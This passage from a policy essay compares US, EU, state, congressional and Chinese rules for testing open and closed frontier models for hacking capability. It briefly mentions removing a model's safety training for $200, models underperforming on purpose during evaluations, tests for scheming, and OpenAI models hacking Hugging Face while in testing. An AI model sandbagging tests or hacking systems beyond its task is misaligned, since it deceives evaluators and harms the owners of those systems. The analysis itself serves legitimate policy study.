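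Officials' reasons for intervening are harder to work out. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, reports that a source told Axios they had acted on GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Yet on June 22, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). CyberGym tests only one skill, so the scores don't show that the two models were equally dangerous. The officials may also have cared about who could use each model, or about the jailbreak. But a developer trying to predict the next decision couldn't have inferred a rule from these cases.

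If officials withdrew the closed model because someone had found a narrow way past its safeguards, that decision is hard to reconcile with their exempting open models from testing less than two months later. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so by the same standard a developer could never publish one with the same abilities.

### The August framework

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to AI companies on August 4. They did not publish it, so the public knows about it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

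A covered model has to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios found the last two conditions undefined, but Ramkumar's sources said that the capabilities in question were in cybersecurity and hacking, and that performance benchmarks would show whether a model had them. They also warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

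These sources expected the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. If Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 isn't advanced enough to count as state-of-the-art, it would go untested even though it is closed. Ending the exemption for open models would then make no difference to Muse Spark 1.2, unless it was considerably more capable than 1.1.

During the review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

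That advice suits closed models, but if officials extended the framework to open ones, they would also have to strip the refusals before testing.

### Why officials exempted open models

The administration wanted to prevent serious security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American closed models.

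Open models had influential supporters too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed them, and that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before. None of this shows that Nvidia obtained the exemption, but the company had both an interest in the outcome and access to the people deciding it. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that increasingly capable open models are harder to control because their developers can't revoke or update them. (Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest as well.)

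The fact that open models are less capable is a poor reason to exempt them from a capability test. The scheme wouldn't cover models below the threshold anyway, so the exemption affects only open models above it, which are the ones officials have the most reason to test.

A better defence is that the exemption gives developers certainty. The threshold is secret, so a small company about to publish a model can't tell whether it will cross it, and with an exemption it doesn't have to worry. But officials could give developers much the same certainty by publishing the threshold, and could still test the few open models that crossed it.

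It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a staged release, which Thinking Machines describes as offering a model through the developer's own service first and publishing the weights later. The model would be closed when the government might want to test it and open a few weeks later. The framework covers the model if its status at launch counts. But if the developer's plans count, a company could avoid review by announcing that it intends to publish the weights eventually.

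### Whether open models have been added

When officials presented the framework to companies on August 4, they said they might include open models later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Daily Signal, 2026). On August 12, WIRED reported that a White House official expected open models to be included within a few months. They would come under the framework once they reached the same "frontier" level as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of WIRED's article.

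Some officials had realised that the exemption could hurt the companies it was supposed to help. If only closed models could get government approval, businesses might be wary of open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to develop them. But they also recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow development.

By early December 2026, the administration had not announced adding open models to the framework, and no news report showed that it had. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions that outsiders could not answer. Officials could have changed the text privately. If so, a developer they hadn't told would still believe it was exempt.

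The official's description also leaves some doubt about whether the threshold for open models would be fixed or would move with the best closed model. If it is fixed at the level of GPT-5.6, open models might reach it between November 2026 and February 2027, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. American open models could take longer, because both models in AISI's estimate were Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme doesn't cover Chinese models. If the threshold moves with the best closed model, an open model that stays a few months behind will never reach it, and the promised extension will have no effect.

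The threshold for closed models is "state-of-the-art," which rises as they improve. If the threshold for open models stayed fixed at GPT-5.6, the government would eventually be testing open models with abilities that no longer qualified a closed model for review. Officials would then have replaced the exemption for open models with a stricter threshold than closed models face, perhaps without meaning to.

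### A threshold that outsiders can't see

Supporters of secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to Mitchell. National security is a good reason to hide the test itself, because if the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about most.

But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the passing score and the procedure. In the blackout example, it would hide the 40 simulated networks but announce that a model qualifies if it gets through half of them, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Developers couldn't practise on the networks, but they would know what kind of ability counted. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly told the Daily Signal that there may be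 good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

A drawback of publishing the score is that a developer could aim to stay just below it. If the developer did this by making the model worse at hacking, the government would have little reason to object. The developer could also train the model to fail on purpose, but testers would need to detect that whether or not the score was public.

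The order offers a partial remedy by letting a developer ask the government whether its model qualifies, but this is easier for some companies than for others. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August briefings. A company that wasn't briefed would have to decide whether to volunteer for a process without knowing its terms. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies.

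Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and officials review a model that scores 52 but not a competitor's that scores 54. If the threshold and scores were public, the first company could complain, and Congress could ask for an explanation. When both are secret, outsiders can't tell a mistake from a favour. The contrast between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber raised this kind of suspicion, though officials may have had a good explanation that they couldn't or wouldn't give.

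Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to give oversight to civilian officials, wants AI governance in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Publishing the framework would answer only part of her objection, because under Trump's order the NSA's director makes the key decision and the benchmark is classified.

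Because the threshold is secret, the public also can't tell whether the exemption has let any dangerous models skip government testing. If the threshold were public, independent testers could run similar tests on each new open model and report whether it would have qualified. After a year, people could see how many dangerous models the exemption had let skip government testing.

### The September accord

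A test shortly before release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Mitchell. Companies therefore need to control models during development, which is part of what six companies promised in September.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. During training and deployment, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent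 auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. (He also signed an executive order that day, but it only directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

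As Mascellino describes it, the accord doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so it covers two developers whose open models are exempt from the August framework. The accord also covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order's benchmark does not. But the commitments apply to "frontier models" in general, and Mascellino mentions no score or level of ability that would trigger them.

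The commitments are the same for everyone, but they are harder to keep for an open model because Meta can't monitor or stop downloaded copies of Muse Spark 1.2. An auditor might decide that Meta's responsibility ends at publication and check only what the company did beforehand. A stricter auditor might conclude that Meta can't promise to control a model during deployment if strangers deploy it. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and they should decide early which interpretation applies.

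On December 3 the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical controls by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These commitments are still voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

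A late audit matters most for an open model, because the auditor would have to finish before the company publishes the weights. The companies could add that condition to their standards in January without waiting for officials to decide whether the testing framework should cover open models.

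## How the European Union, US states, bills in Congress and China draw the line

The American testing framework is voluntary, and officials have kept its text secret. The European Union, three US states and China have published rules that developers must follow, and members of Congress have proposed several more. The table compares the main ones. (For Congress, it uses the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026. One of them has since revised it.)

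| Rule | What triggers the duties | Open models | Required tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Less paperwork below the line, no relief above it | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with levels the developer sets | The Commission, though developers don't need its approval first |
| California and New York laws | More than 10^26 operations; further duties depend on revenue | Same as closed | The developer's own | Nobody |
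| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations; further duties depend on revenue and spending | Same as closed | The developer's own; licensed outsiders check the largest companies | The Commerce Department |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering an AI service to the public | Cover services, not weights | Tests of what the model says, with pass marks | The government |

### The European Union

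Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, much like the American requirement of "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and on its own it would be just as hard to apply.

To make the rule workable, the EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

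The Commission can still add a model that falls below the line to the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the number of weights, the training data, benchmark results, how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The annex gives no scores and doesn't rank the criteria, so the Commission would have to judge the model as a whole. One criterion suits open models badly, because a model has high impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a business that downloads the weights doesn't have to register with anyone.

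Open models get some relief below the systemic-risk level. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama models don't qualify for the exemption, even though anyone can download them.

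Open models lose the relief if they carry systemic risk, and their developers then have the same duties as everyone else. The presumption of systemic risk covers Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama model but not OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out a year later and scores far higher on common tests of scientific reasoning. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion pieces of text, which took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours on gpt-oss-120b. Even if each chip performed 10^15 operations every second without a pause, the total would be only about 7.6 × 10^24.

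The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. The details of the tests are in the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025, not in the Act itself. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it another way. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* mentions that American companies have signed, but Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't.

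Signatories always have to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they define levels based on what a model can do and explain which levels they consider acceptable. Their testers have to try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as someone misusing the model realistically would. The testers also have to watch for models that underperform on purpose and get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators.

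This is close to testing every model without safeguards and then testing the safeguards separately. Protections must withstand attack, including by fine-tuning, and the developer must consider how it releases the model. A signatory that publishes weights therefore gets little credit for refusals that somebody could remove for $200. The test is the same for open and closed models, but it will often be harder for an open model to pass.

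The code also exempts developers from its rules against theft for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free download. But each strong open release then reduces the protection that the code demands for closed models. Somebody also has to decide which model is more capable if the public one is better at writing and worse at hacking.

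Each developer sets its own levels, so the code doesn't create a single capability threshold. One company could treat a model as too dangerous if it got through 20 of the 40 simulated networks, while another could set the level at 32. Both would have to justify their choice to the Commission's AI Office, which could push them toward similar levels over time.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as the large Llama model, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce requests for documents, so an investigation could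 be well under way before the public hears of it.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so an order would fully contain an open model only if it came after the company's notification and before the release.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The first version would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of such a model, which would have made open release impossible because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators later limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, so a company could have met it and still published its weights. The company would also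 have had to take reasonable care that altered versions didn't cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

After that controversy, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's objection to judging models by size. Any developer that trains a model above that threshold must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

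New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. New York still gives developers less time to report incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

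Illinois followed with SB 315, and OpenAI describes it and the other two as a "harmonized" approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging, in the states and abroad, that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 draws the same line for open and closed models. It applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights clearly counts.

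The revenue threshold may still favour open developers, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have to describe the model and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, would need one whether it published or hosted the same model.

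The laws in California and New York require a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. They don't prescribe a test or a passing score, but they give some legal force to the thresholds that companies choose for themselves. If a developer promised not to release any model that could take over a hardened network, and then released one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

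But the company could change its promise first, as long as it published the new framework within 30 days and explained the change. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million. And neither state lets an official block a release, so a developer willing to say openly that its model is dangerous could still publish the weights.

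The threshold of 10^26 operations is the more serious weakness, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. A model trained using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is too small to trigger SB 53's duties.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any comparable law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

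The most detailed proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grew out of a 269-page discussion draft released in June, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into the separate FRONTIER bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

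The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) said that the June draft would require transparency reporting only at the frontier, "exempting open source-developers, startups, and lower resourced organizations". This groups open developers with small organizations, and many of them are small. But the July bill's definitions contain no exemption for open developers. An open developer, like a closed one, avoids the duties only if its models or its budget are small enough.

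The July bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below. A company enters the first tier by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It enters the second if, over three years, it has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The third tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In that tier, a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department also judges whether the company's protections are adequate.

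Under the bill, "adequate" means that the benefits a developer can expect from a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The same standard applies to open and closed models, but the calculation differs because publishing the weights can increase both the benefits and the risk. A verifier would have to quantify these effects, and nobody has an established method for doing that.

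Developers also couldn't excuse a model by pointing to other AI models that are just as dangerous. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not last year's DeepSeek model, because "foundation model" covers general AI models of every size. This baseline is fixed, like the one Google uses for cyberattacks, so a series of small increases in danger wouldn't go unnoticed.

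The July text also covers models that start closed and become open, listing "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and a new public disclosure. If Meta hosted a covered model for six months and then published its weights, the first assessment might not be enough. The August framework doesn't settle whether it would be.

A less sensible provision would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. They would have to review the thresholds every two years and consider how much more efficient training had become. If the next generation of models reached the same abilities with a third of the compute, the number of covered models could shrink even as the danger grew, and officials could not respond by lowering the thresholds. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold in either direction.

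According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the department could suspend a model's development or release if the model posed an urgent danger. The Foundation also says the July bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. The paper compares it with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

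The bills in Congress differ in who tests models and when the government decides. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. The MONITOR Act also uses verifiers, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

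Approval before release is the strongest of these powers over open models because the developer still has every copy when the government decides, whereas an emergency order may come after others have downloaded the model.

The announcement of the SAFE AI Act's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get this authority almost at once, while most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect. The routine tests that might reveal a dangerous open model before publication wouldn't start until then.

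The announcement applies the act to "frontier models" but doesn't define the term or mention open weights. The definition matters because government evaluators could run excellent tests and still miss a dangerous open model if the act sent them only to companies above a compute threshold.

An earlier bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would also use size to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. The Department of Energy would test for "scheming behavior", loss of control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries, but only in models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

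### China

China's main rule, the Interim Measures for generative AI, has applied since August 2023 to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of the model's training compute or dangerous capabilities.

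Publishing weights isn't in itself a service to the public. When Z.AI offers GLM-5.3 to Chinese users through its own app, China's measures apply to the app. They would also apply to another company that downloaded the weights and built a public chatbot with them, but not to someone who runs the model privately. American officials explicitly excluded open models from their framework, whereas China's measures don't cover the weights because they regulate services to the public.

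The tests are more exact than anything in Western law. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published requirements for these assessments. The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of them to do with political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights. It then draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list of permitted ones. (The last requirement discourages a company from making its model refuse everything.)

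A developer in China therefore knows the passing score in advance, which American developers have asked for but not received. But the tests evaluate the product with its safeguards working, so a model capable of hacking into a power company would pass if it refused to discuss the subject.

The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities. (It is separate from the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that uses red and yellow lines.) The committee's framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that flaws in open models can pass into whatever people build on them. It recommends grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. But it is guidance, and it doesn't specify a capability level at which developers should keep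 a model's weights private.

Whether the government will set such a level was debated in 2026. At a Shanghai conference in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues against reading this as a firm commitment. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. The 2023 measures likewise give "equal emphasis" to development and security. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

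China has several reasons to let open releases continue. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and help young companies attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that don't have enough chips to serve every customer, since people who download a model run it on their own hardware. And they undercut the prices of American competitors.

Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt a crackdown on open models than dissidents using them to evade censorship, which is the cause some outsiders expect. He doubts the censorship explanation because Chinese internet users face identity checks and surveillance whichever model they use, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. His view seems right, and a cyber threat would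 give the Chinese government much the same reason to test models for hacking ability as the US government has.

Webster is also confident that officials could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Since they didn't stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, he infers that they didn't consider those models an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, but officials who had never tested the models for dangerous abilities would also have allowed the releases, so companies can't learn much from them about where the limit is. As in the United States, the government can intervene without first telling developers what would make it do so.

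### Three models under these rules

The three hypothetical models used earlier to compare triggers show how much the choice of rule matters. The first is a closed model that can hack and was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The second is an open model with the same skill, trained with a tenth of the compute. The third is a closed translation model as large as the first.

In the EU, the first and third models would count as carrying systemic risk, although the translator's developer could ask for an exception. The open model would not, unless the Commission designated it. The laws in California and New York, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, would cover none of the three, because even the largest used only half of the threshold of 10^26 operations. In China, each model would need an assessment if somebody built a public chatbot on it, whether or not it could hack.

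President Trump's June order is the only one of these rules that would single out the two hacking models and not the translation model, provided its classified benchmark works. But its tests are voluntary, and the August framework would exclude the open model.

Suppose that each developer had used ten times as much compute. The European presumption would then cover all three models. The American state laws would cover the first and third, so they would still include a harmless translator and miss the open model that can break into networks. Because these laws measure size, they would miss a model with that little compute whether it was open or closed.

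California, New York, the July FRONTIER Act and, above its threshold, the EU already apply the same line to open and closed models, based mainly on compute. Developers then test the capabilities of the models that the line selects. Such a rule could also cover dangerous small models without treating open ones separately, but someone would have to test models below the line, and a regulator would need the power to act on the results.

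The European Commission has that power, through its right to designate models. The power would probably be easiest to use on an open model, since the Commission's scientific panel could download the weights, remove the refusals and run the tests without waiting for the developer to grant access.

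## Whom the rule can reach once weights are public

The Commission's scientists can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission, but the result is little use unless somebody has to act on it. Suppose Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2, and a later test shows that it gets through 23 of the 40 simulated networks, which puts it over the threshold. By then a start-up has trained it further, Hugging Face is hosting both versions, a cloud company is running them for customers, and someone has saved a copy on a home computer.

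### From the developer to the private user

Meta can publish a warning, offer a corrected version, report any incidents it hears about and hold back its next model, but it can't recall the copies. The law therefore holds Meta responsible mostly for what it did before publication, for instance by fining it for hiding a bad test result.

A regulator can identify and fine the start-up, so it can require the company to document its changes, test its version and keep the safeguards in. If the start-up sells a product, it may also have to pay for harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable for them, but that liability does little about people who misuse a model without selling anything.

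When a regulator names a model, a hosting site can remove its files, check who uploads them and hold back new versions, but it can't test every model it hosts. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to the same paper. A full-length attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so one attempt for each of those models would cost about $92 million, and nearly all of them would be far too weak to justify it. A site can recognise exact copies of a removed file by a short code calculated from it, but this method misses any copy in which even one weight has been changed.

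A cloud company that runs Muse Spark 1.2 and sells access to it sees every request and can filter, monitor and close accounts, much as Meta would. A law could require such a company to monitor for misuse. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and for how many chips, but usually not what they are running, so a law could require it to check customers' identities.

Monitoring by hosts, the companies that run models and sell their answers, would cover a lot of ordinary use. Chinese open models accounted for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosts, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. All of those users went through a host, but an attacker who expects to be watched will avoid one.

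In 2025, the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Few companies could honestly give such a guarantee. A duty to run a specified test and apply specified filters would be easier to meet and enforce.

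If someone runs a copy at home, police can prosecute them for an attack, but nobody can monitor what they do with the model beforehand. Organisations are easier to reach. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running the model themselves have to handle access controls, logging and monitoring. A government could require this of the banks and hospitals it already supervises.

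### When a modifier becomes responsible

The EU has a rule for deciding when someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original. (If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the line for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.)

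Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that. Researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. Meta had trained the model on about two trillion pieces of text, which took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, so the one-third line would be 2.8 × 10^23. At $2 an hour, $200 rents a chip for 100 hours. Even running at a full 10^15 operations a second, the chip would perform only 3.6 × 10^20 operations in that time, less than a seven-hundredth of the one-third line.

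Substantial retraining can also fall below the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so a company could use 700,000 chip-hours, at a cost of about $1.4 million, to modify it before becoming a provider. That would be enough for much of the specialist training that OpenAI feared a capable attacker might do.

The guidelines sensibly aim to spare users such as a hospital that adapts a model to its own records. A lower compute threshold would cover many of these users and still miss the $200 modification.

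A capability trigger might close the gap if the law made anyone who publishes a version above the threshold responsible for it. Suppose testers had removed Muse Spark 1.2's refusals before release and it had scored 23. Removing the refusals after release would add nothing to the score, and Meta would be responsible because the model was already above the threshold. But if the model had scored 19 without its refusals and the start-up's training raised it to 23, the start-up would be responsible, however little compute it had used. The rule would also cover a series of small changes by different people, because it applies to the finished version.

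But the start-up would have to test its model to know its score. Ten attempts at each of 40 networks, at $46 an attempt, would cost $18,400, which is affordable for a security company but not for a student. The regulator could require testing only from people who start from a model near the threshold and train it on material from a dangerous field. Meta would then have to publish its model's worst-case score, so that people building on the model could tell how close it was to the threshold.

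A capability trigger would therefore close the gap in the law only for modifiers the authorities can find. Someone who uploads a modified version anonymously from abroad won't test it, and a government would have to rely on the hosting sites to take it down.

### Developers who don't submit their models

A foreign developer can also ignore the original test. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful models with open weights. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the voluntary American framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

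The EU can reach further because its rules apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU before offering it there. If the developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company still builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. An EU fine still has little effect on a developer with no business in Europe.

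Testing is easier than enforcement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI reported on four Chinese models between May and September 2026.

| Model | Report | Comparison | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1 | Similar overall to GPT-5, about 8 months older | Hard hacking puzzles: 32% (estimated from a subset), against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5 |
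| GLM-5.2 | July 17 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, and to Opus 4.6 in cyber | Same puzzles: 39%. ExploitBench: 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 23 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best closed models | ExploitBench: 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in this comparison |
| GLM-5.3 | September 17 | The most capable open model in cyber | |

(The ExploitBench percentages count partial progress towards an exploit.)

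CAISI compares models across several tests using a method from exam grading. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

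DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as models only two months older. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is more convincing, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public. CAISI isn't neutral, since its job includes promoting American technology. But at least one of its comparisons is backed up by Britain's AISI, which also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking puzzles.

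CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, so these were not worst-case tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, so its refusals probably did little to lower its hacking scores. It refused some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did.

### What became of the June order to stop publishing

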